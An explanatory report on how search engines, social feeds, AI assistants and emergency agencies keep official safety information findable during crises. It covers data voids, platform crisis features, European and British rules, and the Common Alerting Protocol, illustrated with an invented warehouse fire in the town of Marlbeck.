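# Keeping authoritative information findable during emergencies amid mass synthetic content

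## Why reliable information is hard to find in an emergency

In a pandemic, war, flood or factory fire, people look for safety information, such as whether to leave, which roads are open and whether the tap water is safe to drink. Governments make bodies such as weather services, health ministries and civil protection agencies responsible for answering these questions. Many people reach those bodies only through a search engine, a social media feed or, more recently, an AI assistant. An agency's warning therefore needs to be findable, meaning that an ordinary person who searches, scrolls or asks an assistant is likely to see it. Since about 2017, search engines, platforms and emergency agencies have built tools to put trusted sources first in a crisis. Generative AI has since made convincing text, images and video almost free to produce. AI assistants have also become a new intermediary between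 agencies and the public, because they read web pages and write one answer from them.

### Demand for facts outruns supply

Within minutes of an emergency, people have many more questions, while those able to answer them correctly are still learning the facts. Most of these questions are crisis queries, meaning that their answers may affect someone's safety and may change within hours.

In an invented example, a warehouse catches fire at 2:10 p.m. in Marlbeck, a town of nine thousand people, and the smoke smells of bleach. By 2:15, several hundred residents have searched for some version of "Marlbeck fire toxic smoke." The fire crew knows that chemicals are burning but not which ones, because the warehouse changed tenants in the spring and the inventory on file is out of date. The county health department cannot advise on exposure until someone has measured the air, and nobody at the town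 hall wants to publish an evacuation zone that a shift in the wind could make wrong. The first official page goes up at 3:10. Until then, searchers find the warehouse company's old brochure site, a weather page, a forum thread about a different fire, and two new articles from websites with no reporter near the town. Both articles identify the chemical as chlorine and recommend leaving by the river bridge, which is downwind of the fire.

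The officials have decent reasons for the delay. An agency that guesses can send people into the smoke, and it will be held responsible if it does. The two websites don't face that risk and may earn advertising money from every visit. Brookings, the Washington research institute, found that the supply of credible information also lagged behind demand in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. It noted that X, formerly Twitter, pays some users according to how many people see their posts. False information can also do harm after the danger has passed. *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026) describes a rumor after the 2023 Maui wildfires that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. The rumor gave survivors who believed it a reason not to apply.

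### Official sources and authoritative sources

An official source is a body with a legal or public duty to inform people in an emergency, such as the US National Weather Service. The U.S. Code puts the Secretary of Commerce in charge of weather forecasting and "the issue of storm warnings", and the Weather Service carries out that duty. The World Meteorological Organization's *WMO Register of Alerting Authorities*, which lists the bodies that member states have named to issue warnings, traces the Service's authority to an act of 1890. Anyone can look up a source's official status in public records like these.

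An authoritative source is one that a search engine, platform or assistant treats as especially reliable on a subject, usually based on an automated judgment. According to Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, the company's systems look for signs of expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, such as links from other prominent websites. Google gives these signs more weight for health, finance, civic information and crises because it considers sites with real expertise less likely to publish falsehoods.

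Official and authoritative sources overlap a good deal, but the mismatches matter in an emergency. A regional newspaper or a university toxicologist may be authoritative on the Marlbeck fire without having any official duty to the town. The Marlbeck fire department is official, but its website has eleven pages and hardly any incoming links, so an algorithm that measures reputation by links may rate it low.

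Official sources can also publish false information. Mellen's *‘Whata Bod’* reported in January 2026 that a Weather Service office in Missoula had posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho that included several towns that do not exist, and that the agency had confirmed generative AI played a role in the errors. A government at war may also have a motive to mislead the public it has a duty to inform. Brookings describes wartime material, some of it directly from the Iranian regime, that exaggerated the damage to the United States and Israel.

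### Data voids

Marlbeck's missing hour is an example of a "data void", a search that turns up few results or none. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term in 2018. The standard account is *Data Voids*, which he wrote with the technology researcher danah boyd. A first version appeared in May 2018 and a fuller one in October 2019. It also covers searches that return plenty of pages but hardly any good ones.

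Most voids do no harm because almost nobody searches for those terms. The 2018 version by Golebiewski and boyd uses the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page held mostly entries that weather, directory and land-price services generate automatically for every town in the country. An outsider could easily have reached that first page with a new web page and some basic optimization. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led anyone to the second page.

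A breaking-news void opens when an event leads many people to search for a term that few had searched for before. Legitimate coverage eventually fills the void, but manipulators work in the meantime. Golebiewski and boyd trace one such case. Few people had searched for "Sutherland Springs" before November 2017, when a gunman attacked a church in that Texas town. Within hours, people on Twitter and the forum site Reddit set out to tie the town, and then the gunman's name, to "Antifa", a loose label for militant anti-fascist activists. They influenced the first page of results and the search box's automatic suggestions, and reporters began to ask whether the link was real. *Newsweek* then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search pages cut it short, so searchers saw the accusation without the attribution. Search engines give news sites more weight than forum posts,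 so the coverage strengthened the association, and even headlines that debunked the rumor repeated it.

Two other kinds of void from the 2019 version also matter in emergencies. In the first, manipulators can coin a phrase and build pages around it long before the public hears it. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019) gives the example of "crisis actors", which conspiracy forums applied to survivors and parents after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The phrase reached national news six years later, after another shooting, and anyone who then looked it up was searching among pages the forums had already built. The second kind involves outdated terms, which the public goes on typing after publishers stop using them, so agencies have reason to be careful about renaming their alert levels.

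Part of the trouble lay in the design of search engines. In *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that designers built them to return something, so they never reported that there was not enough information. Google calls the problem an "information gap" and has since put warning banners above some searches of this kind. Golebiewski and boyd doubted that removing bad pages could close a data void, because new ones surface when there are no good pages to replace them.

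Easily generated text makes a data void harder to recognize. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, count a search as a void when its results are scarce, unstable, or dominated by unreliable or irrelevant sites. A void can therefore contain many pages, and a search engine that checked only for scarce results would miss it.

### How search engines, feeds and assistants choose

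Google divides search into crawling, indexing and serving. There is no central registry of web pages, so programs called crawlers find new ones by following links from known pages or reading lists that site owners submit. The engine then analyzes each page, groups it with near-duplicates, picks one page to represent the group and stores the result in an index. When someone types a query, the engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them. Google doesn't guarantee that it will crawl, index or serve any given page. The Marlbeck fire department's page can't compete for a place in the results until Google has discovered it.

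Search engines order pages by ranking signals, which are measurable features such as matching words, incoming links or a site's reputation. In an emergency these signals can conflict. Google favors recent pages where it expects people to want them. For example, a search for "earthquake" usually brings up advice on preparation, but soon after an earthquake it may bring up news. In Marlbeck, this preference helps whatever is new at half past two, including the articles that recommend the bridge, and helps the official page at ten past three. Incoming links favor established sites, but a page that is minutes old has had no time to collect any of its own.

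Google generally shows no more than two listings from one site among the top results, so even when an agency ranks first, other sites fill most of the page. Google also limits how much a site's ranking benefits from a web address that exactly matches a search, which makes it less effective to register an address that combines the town's name with the word "fire".

A social feed starts without a question. The system guesses what each person will want to look at. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* sets out the sequence: the system gathers a pool of public posts, leaves out those that break its rules, predicts how the user will respond to each, and places the highest-valued posts first. The predictions cover such things as viewing time, likes, shares and screenshots. X published code for its own feed in January 2026, and PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, went through it.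 For each post a model estimates the probability that a particular user will take each of fifteen actions, and the system adds the estimates up:

score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w₁₅P₁₅

Each P is the probability of one action, and each w is that action's weight. Actions such as likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocking, muting, reporting and "not interested" have negative ones. X did not publish the values. None of the fifteen actions measures accuracy. Reporting is perhaps the closest, but users may report a post because it annoys them.

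Two details of that code could work against an emergency agency. The model scores each post independently of the others in the batch, so an official correction in the same batch does not lower a false claim's score at that step. A later step lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same account to keep the feed varied. That is sensible on an ordinary day, but it may push down updates from a fire department that posts every ten minutes.

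AI assistants add steps to search. In Google's method, retrieval-augmented generation, the ranking systems fetch relevant pages from the index and a language model writes an answer that links to them. The model also generates several related queries and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT uses an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted searches, looks at the results and may then search again more narrowly.

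An assistant that answers a question by running several searches still relies on the pages that the search engine ranks highly. The extra queries may turn up an official page that the original wording missed, or they may lead into narrower searches, where data voids (topics with little reliable information) are more common. The biggest change is that the person sees one answer instead of a list of results. They can no longer notice for themselves that the results disagree, so they depend on the assistant to mention it.

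### Synthetic, false, or in the way

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video produced by a generative AI system. Flooding means publishing so much on a subject that it displaces reliable information people would otherwise have seen. Public debate tends to confuse both with falsehood, but whether AI made an item, whether it is false, and whether it displaces something better are three separate questions.

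Knowing whether a message is synthetic often doesn't settle whether it is official or true. If an emergency manager had a chatbot draft an evacuation notice, then checked it and sent it out, the notice would be synthetic, official and true. Bittle (2026) discusses this possibility in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, taking the view that chatbots could help with a job people do badly, provided the public takes the messages seriously. The Missoula map was synthetic and official, but it was wrong. Some of the false footage of the Iran war that Brookings describes came from Ukraine or from video games, so even a perfect detector of generative AI would not have flagged it. Some open-source investigators also cited supposed AI detection to dismiss authentic images. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that people gain by dismissing true but inconvenient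 material as fake.

Displacement is the easiest of the three to overlook because it can happen without anyone publishing false information. Suppose forty websites respond to the Marlbeck fire with generated guides to sheltering from chemical smoke, all of them accurate. In search results, the guides push down the one page that shows which streets to evacuate. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, but residents of those streets would be worse off than if the guides had never appeared. Google's spam policy covers the mass production of pages for every variation of a query when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings, but enforcement would help in Marlbeck only if it took effect within an hour.

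### Where findability fails

Reliable information can fail to reach a searcher at three points, and a repair at one does little for the others.

Reliable sources may not have published anything yet. In Marlbeck, none had until ten past three, and better search ranking could not have produced the missing page. At most, a search engine or assistant could have helped by reporting that no confirmed information existed yet, and perhaps by pointing to the fire department as the place where it would appear.

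A reliable page may exist but rank low. A crawler may not have visited it yet, or a small official site may have weaker ranking signals than the larger or faster sites it competes with. Floods of synthetic content do harm by pushing reliable pages further down the results.

The system may also retrieve the right page and misread it. After Google's AI-written search summaries made some widely shared errors in May 2024, Google's *AI Overviews* attributed them to misinterpreted queries, misinterpreted language on web pages and a lack of good information. One summary had answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Almost nothing serious existed on the subject, so the error came from both a lack of good information and a misreading of the article.

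An assistant can misread official advice as well as jokes. Marlbeck's official page might advise people north of the canal to leave and everyone else to stay indoors with the windows shut. An assistant that retrieves the page but leaves out the condition would tell the whole town to leave, sending people into the smoke who should have stayed indoors, while correctly citing the fire department.

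## What search engines and platforms did in the pandemic, wars and disasters

In a crisis, search engines and platforms can make reliable information easier to find by showing it in a box above the ordinary results, changing the order of the results, or removing competing material. The choice matters most when the trusted source turns out to be wrong, because people can still compare it with the other accounts below a box, but not with accounts that have been removed. Company help pages, policy announcements and laws describe these measures and are good evidence of what their writers intended, but only audits and experiments can show what people saw and whether it helped them.

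### Google's crisis alerts

Google launched SOS Alerts in 2017. Its launch post, *Helping people in a crisis*, describes a box that may appear at the top of the results when someone searches for an incident or its location. The box contains maps, top stories and, when available, authoritative local information such as emergency phone numbers.

Google first identifies an emergency by combining AI-powered early detection, data from authoritative sources and vetting by its own crisis specialists, according to *Real time alerts and information*. Its teams then collect material from government agencies, first responders, trusted news outlets and charities, according to Google's *SOS Alerts FAQs*, and add content from Google News, Google Maps and the traffic app Waze. When deciding whether to show an alert, Google considers internet connectivity in the area, the impact on the ground and whether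 official content is available. It gives no thresholds and doesn't promise an alert for every major crisis.

People near the event may see emergency numbers and translations of useful phrases in the alert, and may get a notification if they have the Google app and location turned on. People farther away have to search to see the alert, and may see a link for donations instead. Google advises anyone who finds no alert to search for both the type of disaster and the name of the place, since a broad query may not bring one up. It also warns that its staff may still be gathering and verifying information.

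Before ten past three, an SOS Alert would therefore have done little for Marlbeck, the invented town with the warehouse fire. Google's criteria include the availability of official content, and none existed yet. Even afterward, a fire in a town of nine thousand might not have qualified. If it had, the alert would have placed the fire department's notice above the two articles recommending the bridge, but the articles would have kept their rankings in the results below.

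Google issues alerts for some hazards without waiting for staff to assemble sources. Its flood alerts appear when a river rises above a warning level that government flood agencies supply, or when Google's models predict that it will. For excessive heat, Google uses the danger threshold of the US National Weather Service's heat index, and also requires that the heat be unusual for the place and last at least two consecutive days. Its fire alerts come from a model that traces the edges of fires in satellite images.

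In these cases Google produces part of the warning itself, so the warning depends on the quality of Google's measurements. Clouds can hide a fire from the satellites, and a small fire, probably including one in a single warehouse, may not show up at all. Google calls its fire boundaries and heat warnings approximate and tells people to check official sources. It also applies a stricter standard to sending a flood forecast to someone's phone than to showing it to a person who searches. That seems right, because a false alarm sent to phones reaches people who never asked for it.

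### Ranking by expertise and trust

An information box appears only for events that someone at Google or one of its systems has recognized, but ranking affects every search, including those about a fire nobody has flagged. Google gives expertise and trust extra weight on subjects such as health and safety, which it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics. *How Google Fights Disinformation*, a white paper the company published in February 2019, says that while a crisis is developing, Google's systems give more weight to authority than to recency or an exact match with the search words.

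This approach reorders results when a query concerns certain subjects, and it removes nothing from the index. Google staff do not pick the top sites individually. The company employs outside raters to judge samples of results against published guidelines, and it uses their ratings to evaluate changes to its systems, not to move particular pages.

Google's preference for authoritative sources conflicts with its preference for fresh pages on breaking news, and Google doesn't disclose how it balances the two in a given hour. In Marlbeck, the preference for authority would count against the two websites that named chlorine, if Google had enough history on them to rate them poorly. It would also count against the fire department's own small site. The regional newspaper would most likely benefit, which is a decent outcome if its reporters have called the fire chief.

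### YouTube's shelves and panels

YouTube ranks search results by relevance, engagement and quality. Engagement includes how long other people watched a video after the same search, which could easily favor a dramatic fake. YouTube says it puts authoritative sources first for news, politics, medicine and science, while for music it often relies on freshness or popularity.

YouTube has also built two news shelves. The Breaking News shelf appears on the homepage for events of national importance, such as large-scale tragedies and natural disasters, and shows videos from news sources that YouTube considers authoritative. YouTube uses Google News to determine whether a story is breaking and matters in the viewer's country. The Top News shelf appears near the top of the results when someone searches for a news topic, and may appear on the homepage of people who watch a lot of news. It shows videos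 from outlets that follow Google News content policies, and YouTube gives CNN and Fox News as examples.

YouTube relies on Google News to detect events, so the shelf can't help in the minutes before reporters publish. A local emergency may never count as nationally important. The eligible sources are journalistic, so a fire department with a clear and accurate video would have no obvious route onto either shelf.

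Early in a news event, there may be little good video because it takes longer to make than text. YouTube then shows a panel in its search results that links to written articles from authoritative sources and reminds viewers that the facts may change quickly. Few other platform measures tell people that information is incomplete, but the panel works only if someone has already written an article.

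Other information panels supply background. Each has its own trigger:

- A panel on a well-known conspiracy subject, such as the Apollo 11 moon landing, appears with searches and videos on the topic and links to a reference work such as Encyclopaedia Britannica or Wikipedia.
- A fact-check panel needs an eligible publisher to have checked the claim and the viewer to search for that claim. YouTube gives the example of "did a tornado hit Los Angeles", which might bring up a fact-check where "tornado" alone might not.
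- A funding panel appears under videos from publishers that receive government or public money, and YouTube had applied it to more than a thousand channels.

None of these panels removes a video. Their content comes from Britannica, fact-checkers and broadcasters' funding records, while YouTube decides which topics and publishers qualify. The fact-check panel is poorly suited to the first hours of a disaster because fact-checkers need time and people in danger tend to ask general questions. A Marlbeck resident would search for "is the smoke toxic" rather than the exact rumor about chlorine.

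### Pandemic hubs and search prompts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, platforms had months of warning and an obvious set of official bodies to point to, a combination that is rare in local disasters. Google launched an SOS Alert for the virus with the World Health Organization (WHO) on January 30, 2020, the day the WHO declared an international emergency. In March it rebuilt the results page for coronavirus searches, grouping symptoms, prevention advice, local statistics and maps into sections and answering common questions with extracts from the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Ordinary links remained, but people had to go past a good deal of health-authority material to reach them.

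In late January, Twitter took the smaller step of showing, at the top of searches for the virus, a prompt linking to the WHO or the national health agency. It also stopped its search box from suggesting phrases likely to lead to unreliable material, which dealt with the kind of manipulation that had followed the Sutherland Springs shooting.

Facebook put links to health authorities above coronavirus search results and, in March 2020, added a COVID-19 Information Center at the top of the News Feed, where users came across official information without looking for it. The center carried updates from the WHO and national health ministries, along with posts that Facebook had selected from journalists and public figures. In April 2020 Facebook reported that it had directed more than two billion people to health authorities' resources through the center and pop-up messages, and that more than 350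 million of them, roughly one in six, had clicked. The company had no comparable figure for how many people understood or followed the advice.

YouTube showed COVID-19 panels on its homepage, in search results and beneath videos about the disease. The panels linked to the WHO or, in some places, to local health ministries in local languages. Because they appeared on every video about the subject, accurate or not, YouTube stated that they were not a judgment of accuracy. Viewers might easily have read them as a judgment or an endorsement. In some countries, the panels also linked to clinical self-assessments, which directed people to suitable care based on their answers.

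All these measures took their content mainly from the WHO and national health authorities. They mostly worked by adding a box, usually triggered by the topic of the search or video. Platforms also removed some content. Facebook deleted false claims that health authorities had flagged and that could lead to physical harm. From May 2020 YouTube prohibited medical claims about COVID-19 that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities. These rules used official sources to decide what other people could post, and most of the later dispute was about that.

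### State media and the war in Ukraine

In a war, unlike in a pandemic, governments are in conflict with one another, and each has ministries whose duty is to inform the public. Before 2022, platforms mostly just labeled state broadcasters. YouTube's funding panel covered both the BBC and RT, the Russian state broadcaster formerly called Russia Today, and viewers had to work out the difference between a publicly funded newsroom and one a government controls.

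After Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, platforms moved from labeling content to removing it. On March 1 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, banned the distribution of RT and its sister outlet Sputnik. According to the DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach*, the ban obliged platforms to take down all of the outlets' content. YouTube blocked their channels in Europe that day and extended the block worldwide ten days later. Facebook ranked posts from Russian state-controlled outlets lower in feeds worldwide. Twitter labeled posts that linked to them and reduced their reach. Outside the EU, the companies decided for themselves how far to go.

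The blocked outlets were state-controlled media, so government accounts stayed in place. On March 10, 2022, Twitter removed posts by the Russian embassy in London claiming that an injured pregnant woman at the bombed maternity hospital in Mariupol was acting. Because the embassy is an official source, a rule that ranked official accounts higher in searches for "Mariupol hospital" would have ranked its posts higher too.

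Ukraine's authorities also had reasons to distort the truth. In the first days of the invasion, official accounts promoted the "Ghost of Kyiv", a fighter pilot said to have shot down several Russian aircraft. In late April the Ukrainian air force acknowledged that he was a myth. The same government was running air-raid warnings on which people's lives depended, and it had every incentive to make those accurate. Brookings described similar wartime exaggerations by the Iranian regime.

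A platform choosing sources during a war would do better to consider what each organization knows and what it gains from a particular claim. A city administration is a good source on which shelters are open, but a defense ministry is a poor source on its own losses and its enemy's crimes. For those, a platform needs reporters or investigators with no part in the fighting. Judging sources this way is harder to automate than a list of approved accounts, and the choices become more contentious as they become more specific.

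### The European rules

The Digital Services Act, Europe's main law on large platforms, has two provisions for crises. Both mainly concern services that the European Commission designates as very large platforms or search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Article 36, the crisis response mechanism, allows the Commission to impose duties on these services. Article 48 covers voluntary protocols.

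Article 36 treats an exceptional situation as a crisis if it seriously endangers security or public health across the EU or in a large part of it. In the final text, published by the Council of the EU (2022), the procedure runs as follows:

1. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, recommends action.
2. The Commission adopts a decision and publishes it. The decision can require a company to assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, to take measures against that contribution, and to report on the results.
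3. The company picks the measures. It might adjust its recommendation system or display official information prominently.
4. The Commission monitors the outcome and reports to the Board at least monthly. If it finds the measures ineffective or disproportionate, it can require the company to review them.

The measures can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. They must be strictly necessary and proportionate, taking account of fundamental rights.

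Many of these limits address early criticism. The EU's negotiators added the mechanism in March 2022, after the invasion, and 38 civil society organizations signed a statement against it in April. They objected that the Commission could declare an emergency on its own and keep restrictions in force for years. The final law requires a Board recommendation and a time limit. The DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, still found the definition of a crisis very broad, since the examples in the law's preamble include emerging conflicts as well as pandemics and natural disasters. It also expected the Commission to have more influence in practice over a company's choice of measures than the text suggests.

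Article 48 addresses findability more directly. It lets the Commission encourage platforms to draw up crisis protocols, which can include prominently displaying information from national authorities, EU bodies or "other relevant reliable bodies". Each protocol must define the crisis it covers, each participant's role, how the measures are activated and when they end, and it must provide for a public report afterward. Joining is voluntary, but a very large platform that joins is audited every year for compliance, so breaking a commitment can eventually have legal consequences.

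Neither article specifies who counts as reliable. The DSA Observatory contrasts this with guidance from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. That guidance allows states to seek prominence for public-interest content but advises them not to force platforms to carry particular items, and it leaves platforms to develop their own detailed criteria. This caution is sensible during a war but perhaps excessive in a flood, when there is seldom doubt about which agency is in charge.

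The Commission appears not to have used the crisis response mechanism in Article 36, at least in its early years. When the war between Israel and Hamas began in 2023, the Belgian member of the European Parliament Tom Vandenkendelaere pointed out in *Crisis response mechanism and so-called trusted flaggers* (2023) that the mechanism was unavailable because the Board did not yet exist. In January 2025 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, still described it as something that could be activated in special cases, according to MLex's *Platforms under DSA have to assess risks for electoral processes* (2025).

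Work under the protocol provision has also been slow. The Commission promised an incident and crisis protocol in its Democracy Shield of November 2025, a plan against foreign interference and disinformation. Jahangir (2025), in *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement*, reported that the protocol would help EU and national authorities coordinate faster during incidents such as election interference. It was still being developed a year later, when the European Board for Digital Services discussed it on November 19, 2026 (European Commission, *Press statement of the European Board for Digital Services*, 2026). The incidents Jahangir names are attacks on public debate, and a protocol built around them could be of limited use to a flood agency trying to get its evacuation map seen.

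The EU's disinformation code deals with the agency's problem more directly. In Measure 22.7, signatories that accept the commitment agree to build features such as information panels, banners, maps and prompts that lead users to authoritative sources on matters of public interest or in a crisis. They report how many people saw and clicked on these features, so a platform could meet the reporting requirement with a panel that changed nobody's mind. The code began as a voluntary agreement, which Twitter left in May 2023, and became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act in 2025. Signatories have since filed their first reports under the new status (Digital Watch, *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*, 2026).

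### British crisis protocols

Britain has moved faster on crisis protocols, with a narrower aim. In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, in northwest England. Before the authorities had identified him, a false name and a false claim that he was an asylum seeker spread online, and riots followed in several towns. According to a UK Government memorandum, Ofcom, the communications regulator, sped up its crisis measures because of the disorder.

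In its *Crisis response protocol* (2026), published on June 9, Ofcom asks platforms to prepare a written plan for extraordinary situations, including local ones, that pose "a serious threat to public safety in the UK" and involve a surge of illegal content or content harmful to children. A platform that identifies such a crisis should activate a temporary response team as soon as reasonably practicable and afterward record how well the plan worked. Large platforms should also open a dedicated channel for the police. The measures apply to services on which users share content, either large ones with at least a medium risk of harms such as terrorism, hate or foreign interference, or those of any size with a high risk. Companies may comply with the underlying law in other ways, but those that follow Ofcom's codes count as compliant. In June 2026 the measures still had to pass through Parliament.

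Ofcom's crisis measures target illegal content and do not ask platforms to make official information easier to find. *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026) is explicit about that target. Forty accurate but useless guides to chemical smoke would break no law, even if they pushed an evacuation notice far down the page, and many false rumors would also be lawful. A police channel might let a platform learn the facts sooner, but Ofcom intends it for managing risk, not for publishing advice to residents. Ofcom's statement comes closest to addressing public information when it mentions an existing power that lets ministers direct the regulator to require companies to say publicly what they are doing about a threat.

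### Withdrawals since 2023

Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) began the retreat from pandemic-era rules in November 2022, when it stopped enforcing its policy against misleading COVID-19 information soon after Elon Musk bought the company. In April 2023 it dropped the labels that had identified state-controlled media, including Russian and Chinese outlets.

Meta, which owns Facebook, ended its special COVID-19 misinformation rules in most countries in June 2023, after the WHO lifted the global emergency. In January 2025 it announced the end of its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. YouTube retired its last separate COVID-19 rules by December 2024. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told the House Judiciary Committee that creators banned under those rules would have a chance to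 rejoin the platform.

In June 2025 Google also announced that Search would phase out special displays for several kinds of tagged information, saying that few people used them. These included ClaimReview, which marks fact-checks, and the special announcement tag, introduced in 2020 so that health agencies, governments and schools could publish notices about testing and closures in a form Search could recognize. The announcement tag was the closest thing Google had to a quick way for small official websites to get notices into Search, although its first version covered only COVID-19.

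Companies withdrew removal rules and fact-checking more than information boxes or ranking preferences for authoritative sources. Google still described SOS Alerts in its help pages in June 2026, and YouTube still had its news shelves and information panels in May 2024, well after the first wave of withdrawals. The European code still commits its signatories to such features.

### The dispute over withdrawal

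Supporters of the withdrawals point to official mistakes. On February 29, 2020, the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks and said they were not effective in preventing people from catching the virus. Five weeks later, the CDC recommended face coverings. In March 2020, the WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne, a position it later abandoned. Under a rule that measured posts against the positions of health authorities, a scientist who contradicted a mistaken position before the authorities corrected it risked losing the post or the account. From February to May 2021, Facebook also removed claims that the virus was man-made, then reversed the policy as calls for an investigation into the virus's origin grew.

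A second complaint concerns government pressure. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Congress in August 2024 that Biden administration officials had pressed the company for months to take down some COVID-19 posts, including humor and satire. Alphabet made a similar complaint in its 2025 letter and acknowledged that reliance on health authorities should not have come at the expense of public debate. In a related 2024 case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue and did not rule on whether the pressure was unlawful.

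Opponents of withdrawal answer that people making urgent decisions need a better guide than popularity. Southport is their strongest recent case, because the false account spread while officials said little, and violence followed within a day. Fact-checkers also dispute that they censored anyone. In reply to Meta's announcement, Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, said that fact-checkers had added context and had never removed posts. Meta decided what to do with the posts that fact-checkers rated false.

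Past official errors are a good argument against removing content that contradicts official advice. They are a much weaker argument against information boxes or ranking preferences, because a reader who sees the WHO's advice at the top of a page can still scroll down to a critic. But boxes can also spread official errors. In the spring of 2020 every major platform was sending people to the WHO, which had just told them the virus was not airborne, and few of those people would have gone looking for an aerosol scientist who disagreed. Dating the advice, showing how it had changed and noting what remained uncertain would have reduced this problem without hiding the source.

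## How emergency agencies send warnings and prove they are genuine

An emergency agency can send a warning straight to phones, radios and sirens, so people receive it without searching. But these messages are short, and many people who get one then look for more information on websites and social media, where the agency has to compete for attention.

### Phone alerts, broadcasts and sirens

American agencies warn phone users through Wireless Emergency Alerts. Cell towers broadcast the message to every compatible phone in the target area, including visitors' phones, and nobody has to sign up. Many other countries use the same method, called cell broadcast. A 2018 rule requires participating US carriers to cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)*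 (2026).

The Emergency Alert System interrupts radio and television. Stations must carry a president's message but can choose whether to carry state and local alerts, and most do. Streaming services don't have to carry any of them. This gap is growing because about half of American consumers aged 18 to 34 mainly use digital media and streaming. The Weather Service also broadcasts around the clock from more than 1,000 transmitters, but listeners need a special receiver.

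All these channels depend on an official deciding to use them. Before Hurricane Katrina made landfall in 2005, state and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama sent no alerts about it through the broadcast system. Some officials reportedly avoid that system because they fear causing panic.

Sirens reach people who have no phone or have switched it off, but they give no verbal message. Maui County's emergency chief did not sound the sirens as fire burned through Lahaina in August 2023. He later explained that residents associate them with tsunamis and might have fled uphill, toward the flames. False alarms can also make people slower to respond. In Carnation, Washington, where sirens warn of a dam failure upstream, a resident told Nautilus that after so many false alarms she would now wait to find out whether the danger was real.

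### One warning's path through the Common Alerting Protocol

Phones, broadcasters and weather radio once needed separate messages. The Common Alerting Protocol, or CAP, lets an agency write one message that all of them can use. The nonprofit standards body OASIS adopted the first version in 2004, and OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) sets out the fields that software reads:

- the sender, the time of sending and a unique identifier
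- the status, which separates an actual alert from an exercise or a test
- the message type, such as a new alert, an update or a cancellation
- the urgency, severity and certainty of the event, each rated separately
- the recommended response, such as "Shelter" or "Evacuate"
- the affected area, in words and preferably also as a shape on a map
- optionally, an expiry time and a link to more information

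A CAP message can hold two blocks of information, each with its own area and response, so Marlbeck's officials could tell people north of the canal to leave and everyone else to stay indoors. An app can then use a phone's approximate location to show the right instruction.

In the United States, the warning would then travel as follows:

1. FEMA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, must already have authorized the county to send alerts, and the county must have bought approved software. A town without access has to ask an authorized state official to send the alert, which takes time. In 2020, authorized local agencies covered about 70% of the population.
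2. An official writes the message and submits it to FEMA's gateway, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). The gateway authenticates the sender and checks that the message follows the CAP format.
3. The gateway passes the alert to cell carriers, broadcasters, weather radio and an internet feed. Broadcasters' equipment uses digital certificates to authenticate messages from IPAWS. These certificates expire, and TV Technology's *Digital Alert Systems Updates Expiring IPAWS Certification* describes a manufacturer urging stations to replace theirs.
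4. Apps and websites collect the alert from the feed, where it carries the alerting authority's digital signature. PreventionWeb, the UN disaster-risk office's information site, names Apple, Microsoft and AccuWeather among the companies that pass official alerts on to users in the affected area.
5. Search engines can take alerts from an agency's own feed. Google, which shows such alerts to searchers, accepts them only from public safety agencies, other public alert providers and partners with the right to distribute their alerts.

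An agency can prove its identity to Google in two ways. It can publish its alert feed over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that secure websites use, so Google can confirm which server the feed came from. It can also sign each alert with a private key, and Google checks the signature with the matching public key. A signature is stronger proof once an alert has been relayed several times, because it stays attached to the message, while HTTPS protects only one connection.

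The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) makes digital signatures optional. If a program can't verify a signature, the standard requires it to process the alert anyway and recommends that it inform the user. This is reasonable in emergencies, since an expired certificate shouldn't block a tornado warning. But an app that can't check signatures has to rely on getting its alerts from a trustworthy source.

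Phone users have no practical way to check whether what looks and sounds like an emergency alert came through the official system, so they have to trust that it did. In 2023 a federal advisory committee proposed a new software interface for phones, partly to stop malware from using the existing one to display realistic false notifications with malicious links.

### What alerts leave out

A phone alert can hold 360 characters, up from 90 before 2019, which is enough for the essentials. Jeannette Sutton, a sociologist who studies warnings at the University at Albany, told Congress that every warning should state its source, the hazard, the location, the time and what people should do. Only 8.5% of the wireless alerts that US agencies sent from 2012 to 2022 contained all five (Sutton, 2025, *Effective Alerts and Warnings*). Many agencies still send 90-character messages, and research has found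 that these delay action.

Jargon makes short warnings harder to use. Sutton and her colleagues found that a significant share of people could not tell whether "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order" meant to get ready or to leave. Snair, Miller and Erwin's *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* includes an invented alert about an ammonia leak that uses "initiate SIP protocols" to mean "shelter in place".

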